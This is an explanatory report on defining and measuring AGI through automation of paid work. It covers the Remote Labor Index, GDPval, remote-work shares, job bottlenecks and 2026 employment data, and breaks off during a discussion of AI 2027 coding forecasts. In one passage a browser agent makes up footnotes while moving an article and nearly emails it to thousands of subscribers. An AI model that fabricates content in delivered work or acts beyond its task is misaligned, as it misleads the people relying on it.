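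At that launch Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use with no downside. The end of the clause certainly made such claims less risky for OpenAI, but it can't fully explain them, because Altman had said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, while the contract was still in force, and OpenAI went on sharing its revenue with Microsoft.

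OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that they also left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work. Evidence of that kind bears most directly on the Charter's definition. Brockman's remarks did not affect who could use the model. OpenAI slowed Astra's release and restricted its most powerful functions to a small group of testers, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes both decisions to a separate threshold for cyberattack capability.

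## The Remote Labor Index and GDPval: scoring AI on samples of paid work

Testing whether AI can do "most economically valuable work" requires a sample of that work and a way to mark the results. Two teams published such tests in autumn 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, bought finished freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index (RLI). For GDPval, named after gross domestic product, OpenAI had professionals write tasks based on their own jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI, so the two scores cannot both be the share of paid digital work AI can do, though each is easily read that way.

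### From brief to verdict

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept 240 projects, most of them bought this way. These had originally taken people more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. Each project consists of a client's brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's.

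In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise stone, a pointed oval, in place of its rectangular emerald-cut one. The client supplied a photo and a table of specifications, and asked for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how AI agents did on such work in July 2026. Each agent had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including several for 3D modelling. A second agent reviewed the drafts as a demanding client would, and the first revised them until the second was satisfied or the money ran out.

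Three judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They can rate it unacceptable, as good as the professional's, or better. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a majority rates the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept it as finished. The automation rate gives no partial credit for such improvements.

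In the first round of tests, the judges took an average of 11 minutes per comparison and agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the AI work was failing, so even unreliable judges would usually agree. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole economy instead of a marketplace. It covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. These 44 occupations pay a combined $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and supplied their own finished work. In one example, cited in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand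 and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices while following World Health Organization standards.

Other experts in the same occupation see the AI's work and the professional's without labels and choose the better one. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. For the published results, human experts graded only a public subset of 220 tasks. They could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. They also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so some wins and losses probably reflect the grader's taste.

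### The scores so far

| Date | Best automation rate on the RLI | Best win-or-tie rate on GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| February 2026 | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| April 2026 | – | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | – |

The Center for AI Safety and the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page now give Fable 5's automation rate as 15.8%, which supersedes the 16.1% in some early reports. One of those reports, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, says that judges had been able to assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The earlier rate matches 35 passes out of 218 and the current one matches 38 out of 240, so the judges probably assessed the other 22 projects later and passed three of them.

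With so few projects, small differences in score mean little. In October 2025 Manus beat its nearest rivals by a single project. Fable 5's score has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus five percentage points, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 20 projects, is unlikely to be due to chance. Manus's score is also lower when projects are weighted by price. It passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%, because the projects it completed were cheap.

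Scale AI's leaderboard lists no model newer than Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, so today's best agents would probably do better than 15.8%.

The newest win-or-tie rates on GDPval come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported scores from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing company Artificial Analysis. These scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, which rank the models against one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page in September gave neither kind of score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older model's work should win roughly 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared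 with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Elo ratings of this kind can't show whether AI matches human experts. The first version of GDPval-AA, as Brand and Burnham described it, included no human work and used an AI model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge for the RLI, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge ranked newer models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project that could mislead a judge, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and AI agents are still poor at that. An AI judge may be good enough to track progress, but a definition with a threshold needs an accurate absolute score.

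### Why the two scores are so far apart

Lenient grading does not explain the gap, because an AI can lose a GDPval comparison with work that a client would happily use. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If GDPval's graders had asked whether a client would accept the work, the scores would probably have been even higher.

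The choice of projects matters much more. Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 23. They dropped work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, which AI does well. The remaining projects lean towards video, product design, architecture and 3D modelling. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the finished work is mostly office documents.

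AI agents are worse at visual work, partly because they struggle to check it themselves. In the October tests, judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One common fault was video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes included written reports, sound effects, logos and code for interactive charts. AI therefore does well at some of the same kinds of work on both benchmarks, but the RLI contains less of that work.

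Task length may not explain the difference in scores, even though the average RLI project took a person 29 hours and the average GDPval task about seven. AI models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI does not fall as projects get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

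APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, is further evidence against length as the main cause. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take an expert about two hours each. In February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%, the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also holds another client's documents and the privacy laws of other places. GDPval gives the agent only the files it needs, which probably explains part of the difference. However, Mercor's task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the low score may understate how well AI would do on ordinary work in those professions.

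The test set-up can also lower a score through *under-elicitation*, which means that the model could have done better with different tools, instructions or time. In the first RLI tests, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it had to operate a desktop as a person would. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files carefully. Before that, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also under-elicits models, because agents must manage 79 unfamiliar tools, many of which only repackage software the models already know how to use.

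Better set-ups would not have closed the gap, though. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% on the RLI after the team extended the time limit and installed more software. The changes in set-up make the later rise harder to interpret, because the July agents had still better tools and the critic as well as newer models. Comparing the July models with one another avoids most of this problem, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, but it also costs more to run.

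### What a perfect score would leave out

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, argue that even full marks on these benchmarks would not show that AI had automated the jobs. In every task, the AI receives one complete request and answers it once. Workers usually have to find out what the client or manager really wants, ask for missing information and respond to comments. They also have to keep their employer's policies and strategy in mind, which none of the benchmark tasks require. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring AI to change other jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Such an AI would assist with separate tasks but would not be a *drop-in replacement*, an AI that can take over a worker's whole role without anyone reorganising the role around it.

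GDPval's own results support part of this argument. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the task instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in a file. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Checking also limits how much time a good AI saves. Suppose a professional tries the AI once, reviews its answer, and does the whole task by hand if the answer is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

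*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the AI's working time, *R* is the time to review its answer, *w* is the AI's win rate and *H* is the time the professional would take alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An AI that worked 90 times faster than the professional therefore saved only 11% of the professional's time.

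At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, with the other numbers unchanged, the total would be about 175 minutes. Even with an AI that never lost, the task would take 28% of the old time, which just misses the forum proposal's 25% threshold for calling a job automatable. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because reviewers get faster with practice and somebody often has to check human work too.

The objection about self-contained tasks applies less to the RLI. Many freelance projects are self-contained, with a clear brief and a price, which is why Scale AI chose them. If AI can finish the project well enough, the client doesn't need to hire anyone for it. But freelancers also find clients, discuss briefs and make changes. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with the client or work in a team, and they accept that an AI with a 100% automation rate might still do worse than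 people at the kinds of work they excluded.

The automation rate also does not account for the AI's cost. Fable 5's limit was $150 per project, not far below the median cost of $200 for a person to do the work. On the cheapest projects, a client could spend more on the AI than on the freelancer.

### Testing AI on one's own job

Epoch AI suggests that people try AI on real tasks from their own jobs and repeat the tests as models improve. In February 2026 one of its researchers did this with three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

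The first was to rebuild the interactive web page for a complicated economic model. Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. The second was to write a newsletter article from survey results. After two rounds of feedback totaling about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours of dull work. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor was over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

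The researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026. They gave it a 50% chance by late 2027 for the web page, mid-2028 for moving the article, and late 2028 or early 2029 for writing one.

These tests cover things that the benchmarks mostly leave out, such as a worker's own standards, a colleague's feedback and awkward websites, but they are much weaker measurements. As with Dean Ball's projects, one person picked the tasks and judged the results. The researcher also made little effort to get the best out of the AI. These weaknesses mean that nobody could base a contract on the result. The February results are also out of date. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 72.6%, with partial credit, for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on a computer. AI may therefore be able to move an article between websites sooner than forecast.

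Even when AI can do all three tasks, the researcher doesn't expect to be out of a job, because the bottleneck will move to other tasks. For example, if Claude became better at writing the questions that Epoch AI's staff prepare before recording a podcast, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. People who predict the end of a job from one task that seems to define it will therefore tend to predict it too early.

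### The benchmarks as evidence of a trend

Brand and Burnham still expect higher scores to go with more useful AI. The RLI is especially suited to measuring change because its projects stay the same and the team keeps nearly all of them private, so that models can't train on the answers. Its automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, so agents have clearly become better at this kind of work, even if some of the improvement came from better tools.

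GDPval has less room left to show improvement. The best model scores 84.9% and graders often disagree, so a gain of a few more points would mean little. About 5% of the tasks are also set at a time that has now passed, so a newer model may be able to look up what happened. One such task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

The RLI's sample is ageing too, since most of the projects with known dates come from the five years before the index's release. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

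In *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares how quickly AI learns to do paid work with how quickly people find new work that AI can't do. He bets that AI is faster, and thinks tests like the RLI will help others judge for themselves. But a fixed set of old projects can measure only how quickly AI learns. To measure how quickly people find new work, someone would have to keep updating the test with the new kinds of work that clients pay people to do.

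The trend is also a poor early indicator of AI that can speed up AI research, because little of the sample resembles that research. Clark reports in the same newsletter that Anthropic's Fable had written the fastest program yet submitted to KernelBench-Mega, a test of writing low-level code for AI chips. At about the same time, human judges rejected 84% of Fable 5's freelance projects.

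## Automating all remote work: what a share of the workforce measures

The Remote Labor Index samples projects that people do on a computer for distant clients. A more ambitious threshold counts AI as highly capable once it can do everything people can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. Robots have developed more slowly than language models, so AI could meet this threshold while people still did all the nursing and roofing. Remote work is roughly a third of all work, but that could mean a third of tasks, jobs or pay, so an AI that met the threshold could not necessarily replace a third of the workforce. The value of automating that third also depends on the work that AI still can't do.

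### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated in three steps what automating all remote work would do to the US economy. It first had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. GPT-4o labeled about 34% of the tasks as remote.

An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of all wages, entirely from home. Epoch AI's result looks similar but counts tasks rather than whole jobs. In its data, only 13% of occupations can have all five of their most important tasks done remotely. Epoch AI suspects that the difference comes partly from the pandemic, which prompted Dingel and Neiman's study and temporarily changed people's standards for remote services. A doctor can see patients by video, for example, but the care may be worse.

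The next step was to estimate how well remote work can substitute for in-person work. Economists express this as an *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, and the automated kind becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper. Farming shrank in this way, from most of output in many pre-industrial societies to 1–2% of US GDP. If σ is above 1, the automated kind becomes a larger part of the economy, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

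Finally, Epoch AI put these numbers into a standard formula for output:

*Y* = (0.34 × *R*^ρ + 0.66 × *N*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of in-person work and *Y* is output, each as a multiple of its present level. Epoch AI assumed that AI would multiply remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person jobs. Out of every 100 workers, the number doing in-person work would then rise from 66 to 83, which makes *N* about 1.26. The formula gives these results for different elasticities:

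| Elasticity (σ) | Basis for the figure | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions of each kind of work | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | The dividing line | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | Epoch AI's optimistic case | 31 times | 300 times |

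Epoch AI used 0.5 in its pessimistic case, which it summarised as a doubling of the economy, and 10 in its optimistic case, which it summarised as growth of more than tenfold. It thinks the optimistic case is more likely.

The result depends mostly on the elasticity. With the remote share fixed at 34%, the economy grows by anywhere from about a quarter to three-hundredfold, depending on the elasticity. The remote share matters less. At an elasticity of 0.5, three quarters of all work would have to be remote before output could rise tenfold. The assumption about displaced workers matters mainly in the pessimistic case, where output would rise by only about 50% if none of them found in-person work.

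The evidence for a high elasticity is fairly weak. Epoch AI relies partly on the pandemic, when about a third of US workers moved to remote work and GDP fell by only about 9%. Fitting the formula to that period gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against putting much trust in the exact number. But the pandemic mainly showed that many people could do their existing jobs from home, which is different from showing what an economy could do with a hundred times as much remote work and only a quarter more builders, cooks and nurses. The figure of 4 comes from a review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled workers, but those estimates also describe much smaller changes in the mix of work.

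The lower rows of the table are therefore hard to believe unless something else eases the shortage of in-person work. AI might ease the shortage by speeding up research, including research on robots. Epoch AI left such effects out of the formula and expects them to raise growth further.

The formula also depends on how many copies of the AI can run. Multiplying remote work by 100 to 1,000 would take tens of billions of AI workers running in data centres. A company could demonstrate that its AI can do any remote job years before anyone has enough chips to run that many copies, so AI could meet the threshold long before the economy doubles.

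### What "half of the workforce" can mean

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and AI can do 2,000 of their 4,000 total hours. It might be able to do 20 hours of each person's work, or all 40 hours for 50 people and none for the other 50.

If AI can do half of each person's work at a company of 100 people, it can't replace any of them outright. The employer could still try to get the same output from 50 people by combining what is left of every two jobs into one. That is easy if all 100 are bookkeepers, but one person may not be able to do half a bookkeeper's job and half a receptionist's well. The employer could also keep all 100 people and aim for twice the output. A forecast that AI will be able to do "50% of the workforce's jobs" is false if AI can do only half of everyone's work, but true if it can do all the work of half the people. A forecast about 50% of working hours is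 true in both cases.

National figures also depend on whether they count workers or pay. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, calculated that software built around a language model could at least halve the time needed for tasks that make up about 42% of US employment, counted in full-time workers, and about 52% of the wage bill. The wage share is higher because AI can help more with well-paid office work than with manual work. A threshold of "half of all work" would therefore be met by wages but not by employment. Including tasks that a chatbot can speed up without special software would raise the totals to about 57% of employment and 66% of wages, which would meet the threshold on both measures.

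None of these figures is a share of workers whom AI could replace. If software halves the time for 42% of the work, it saves 21% of the hours. The ratings of what AI can speed up also date from 2023, so they probably miss much of what current agents can do.

Bouquet and Sheffi derived these weights from surveys of how often people do each task. They counted a daily task as 260 times a year and an hourly one as 2,080, then assumed that doing any task once takes the same amount of time. This gives too little weight to rare but long tasks, such as preparing a court case, though doubling the time for non-routine tasks changed the weights only moderately. The weights are probably still better than a simple count of tasks, because the three biggest tasks in an average occupation take up about 31% of the work. Epoch AI's 34% is a share of tasks and might be quite different as a share of hours.

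The wage figures need more care because Bouquet and Sheffi value each hour of a job at the same rate. An hour of a surgeon's paperwork counts at a surgeon's pay, even though the hospital pays that much because the surgeon can operate. Weighting by wages helps estimate how much of a country's payroll AI could affect, but a count of workers is better for estimating how many people might need new jobs.

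### The last tenth of a job

If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in a job, and people must still do the rest at their old speed, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating half of the hours can at most double output per worker, and automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold. This holds however fast or cheap the AI is, because the work people must still do becomes a *bottleneck*, the part that limits total output. If people also spend 5% of the original hours checking the AI's work, the limit in the 90% case drops from ten times to about 6.7 times.

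The last few percentage points therefore matter far more than the earlier ones. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from ten times to a hundred times, while going from 0% to 9% raises it by only a tenth. Forecasters who use 90% to mean "nearly everything" are choosing a level at which the need for people still limits output a great deal. This applies when AI can do 90% of the hours in every job. If it could instead do all the work in 90% of jobs, those jobs would have no such bottleneck.

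Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same percentage in May 2026 when he said that after AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans points out that this is only one possible outcome. Suppose AI automates 90% of the work of 100 lawyers, making each ten times as productive. If clients want ten times as much legal work, all 100 stay employed. If clients want only three times as much, firms need 30 lawyers.

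Automating some of a job's tasks also changes the rest of the job. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can put more care into strategy, which may make their time more valuable. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping may be left with the harder problems, so wages could rise while fewer people qualify for the job. In other occupations, AI may remove the hardest part, so more people can do the rest for lower pay. Gans therefore treats exposure figures, like those of Bouquet and Sheffi, as a guide to where change may happen rather than a forecast of jobs.

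### How firms regroup the work

Firms can also reduce a bottleneck by reorganising the work around it. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models a firm that groups production steps into tasks and tasks into jobs. Narrow jobs let the firm hire cheaper specialists, but passing work from one person to another takes time. AI also lets the firm chain steps together, so that AI does several in a row and a person checks only the final result.

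Suppose a report takes three steps. AI succeeds at the first and last steps 90% of the time and at the middle one 50% of the time. A person spends ten minutes on each attempt, giving the AI a request and checking the result, and repeats this until the AI succeeds. The person could do the middle step by hand in 15 minutes, less than the 20 minutes it would take on average with AI. Using AI only for the outer steps takes about 37 minutes on average. But if the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the finished report, each attempt succeeds about 40% of the time and the report takes about 25 minutes on average. The firm therefore saves time by giving the middle step to AI, even though a person is faster at that step alone.

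A small improvement in AI can also change how the whole job works. If AI succeeded at the middle step only 30% of the time, the chain would take about 41 minutes and the person would keep that step. At 35%, it would take about 35 minutes, and the firm would give the step to AI. A definition based on the share of steps at which AI beats people would show no change, because a person is still better at the middle step.

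Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for chaining in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. AI tends to do adjacent tasks in an occupation's workflow, and people use it less in occupations where the suitable tasks are scattered. The evidence is limited because a GPT model generated the order of tasks in each occupation. But if the pattern holds, two occupations with the same share of automatable tasks could lose very different numbers of jobs.

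### Wages when AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo takes the workforce share to its limit by assuming that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing indefinitely. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is *supplementary*, because the economy can keep growing even if the amount of it stays fixed. Possible examples are hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

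In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If one essential kind of work were left to people while computers produced ever more of everything else, that work would become valuable enough to justify using computers for it too. People might still do some supplementary work without AI, and they could work alongside AI on the rest.

AI that can do every job need not leave anyone unemployed, because computing power still costs something and a person who saves some of it is worth paying. That person's wage is limited to the value of the computing power that would replace them. If the computing power needed for an hour of bookkeeping could otherwise produce $15 of output, no employer should pay a bookkeeper more than $15 an hour. Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI but to stop rising with the economy. If total pay settled at $10 trillion while output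 grew from $20 trillion to $2,000 trillion, workers' share of income would fall from 50% to 0.5%.

In this economy, AI would fully meet a definition based on what it can do, but might never meet one based on unemployment. Restrepo's result also depends on AI being able to do in-person work. If AI could do only remote work, physical work would remain a bottleneck, and people could still earn high wages doing it. His model describes where the economy ends up, not how quickly it gets there.

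### Which year's work

Restrepo's AI can do every kind of work, so its definition doesn't depend on which jobs exist in a given year, but a definition based on any smaller share of work does. When farming was most of the economy, someone might have defined transformative machinery as machines able to do half the work people then did. Farm machinery and other inventions met that standard long before anyone built a language model, but people didn't run out of work. Gans describes two effects that economists use to explain this: technology displaces people from some tasks, and innovation creates new tasks that people do better.

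Suppose AI takes over 60 of every 100 jobs that exist in 2026, and by 2036 the people who held them have moved into new jobs that AI can't do. AI can then do 60% of the jobs that existed in 2026 but none of the jobs people hold in 2036. If a bet on a 50% threshold doesn't name a reference year, both sides could claim to have won.

Measuring against the jobs of 2026 settles the bet but makes it easier for slow automation to pass the threshold. If ordinary software took over 1% of those jobs each year, the share would reach 50% in 2076 without any highly capable AI. Measuring against the jobs that exist at the time avoids this, but the self-pollution that Second Thoughts describes could then keep the score near zero. A forecast could use the 2026 list with a deadline, such as 50% by 2032, so that only fast progress counts.

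Even with a fixed list of occupations, the work in each one can change while its name stays the same. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors. If AI starts reading the scans, a hospital might combine advising doctors and checking the AI in one job, or hire a separate specialist to do the checking. Counts of radiologists from before and after the change would then cover different jobs.

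### Replaceable and replaced in 2026

Employment figures for 2026 don't show AI replacing close to half of the workforce. The clearest signs of change are in young people's employment, and even these differ between countries.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs in US payroll records from the company ADP up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

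Employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while employment in the less exposed group grew by about 10%. Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from growth there, so it does not mean employers replaced 19% of the exposed workers. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They found that it is widest where people use AI to automate tasks, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger than in national surveys.

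Hiring in France has also slowed, according to *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 8% in the least exposed. Permanent contracts also ended 23% less often in the most exposed occupations and 6% less often in the least exposed. When fewer people join and fewer leave, a firm's headcount can stay about the same, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not fall significantly compared with other firms. The firms reported their use of AI only in early 2026, well after hiring had started to diverge, so the study can't establish that AI was the cause.

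In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs less exposed to AI. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* compares hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could more easily substitute for people. If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring in Canada, the second group should have had the larger fall. Statistics Canada economist Tahsin Mehdi points to tariffs and changes in immigration as other influences.

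It isn't clear that young people are affected most. In France, the credit insurer Coface and a research group on threatened jobs compared vacancies instead of hires. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that vacancies grew more slowly in exposed occupations at every level of experience, with no statistically significant difference between beginners and people with more than four years' experience. Coface and the research group found similar shortfalls in Germany and Sweden, but they did not show that AI was responsible in any of the three countries.

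The most relevant result for the remote-work threshold comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They found no unusual rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, but some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available. One summer is limited evidence, and graduates who can't find an office job may take another kind of job and not be counted as unemployed.

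AI use has spread much faster than any measurable job losses. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions, and that firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. If firms do this by leaving posts empty, the lost jobs won't appear in a count of redundancies. A forecast about the share of workers AI has *replaced* would therefore need an estimate of how many people firms would otherwise have hired, and estimates in the 2026 studies differ even for young workers.

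## The superhuman coder and the automated coder in AI forecasts

It is hard to count the workers AI has replaced across a whole economy. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to forecast something much narrower: when AI will take over the programming at a leading AI company. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which this happens in 2027 and AI soon improves itself far beyond human ability. The group has since changed both its dates and the milestone.

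### Nine hundred times the engineering staff

The milestone in *AI 2027* is the *superhuman coder*. Under the definition Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give in *Timelines Forecast*, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer would take. The tasks cover every speciality among the company's researchers, but people can still choose the direction of research and decide which experiments matter most.

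A company with 100 research engineers would therefore need 3,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A program that takes that engineer 30 working days would take an agent one. Together, the agents would do the work of 90,000 engineers that good, or 900 times the work of the existing staff even if all of them were as good as the best. Task parity would require neither the extra agents nor the extra speed.

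But the forecasters thought AI could get from one level to the other quickly. Eli Lifland estimated that an AI able to do all this work at a human's cost and speed would need about seven more months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to become cheap and fast enough to meet the definition. If he is right, the definition's two thirtyfold requirements greatly increase the output required while delaying the forecast date only slightly.

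The forecasters chose coding because they expected its automation to speed up AI research. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecast, calls coding agents the first step in the scenario's timeline. AI that writes and runs experiments helps a company build better AI, which can then take over more of the research, including deciding what to try. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Nikola Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. Both estimates are far below 900 because experiments need computing power as well as code. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, as both forecasters assumed for 2024, and computing power keeps growing at its previous pace, overall AI progress would be about three to five times faster.

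### Two ways to estimate the date

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. In early 2025, the best public model could complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes about 80% of the time. They estimated that this length was doubling every four and a half months, and each chose the length at which a superhuman coder would have arrived. Jurkovic chose six weeks of human work. Lifland chose ten years, because the test tasks are tidier than real ones and the people who set the human times were not the best engineers.

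If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled at a steady rate from March 2025, AI would reach six-week tasks around the end of 2028 and ten-year tasks in spring 2031. But both forecasters gave a 40–45% chance that growth would be *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. AI would then reach six-week tasks in summer 2027 and ten-year tasks in spring 2028. Setting the threshold at ten years instead of six weeks therefore moves the date back by more than two years under steady doubling, but by only eight months under superexponential growth.

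The forecasters then added four months for cost and speed, subtracted about a month because companies have models before the public does, and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. With these adjustments, both had a median of 2027.

Their second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as making a piece of low-level code run faster. Each task has a score that an agent can check as it works. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the benchmark as *saturated* at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would average in eight hours per task. The median person scored 0.66 in that time, and the best AI scored about 0.6 with several attempts allowed. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

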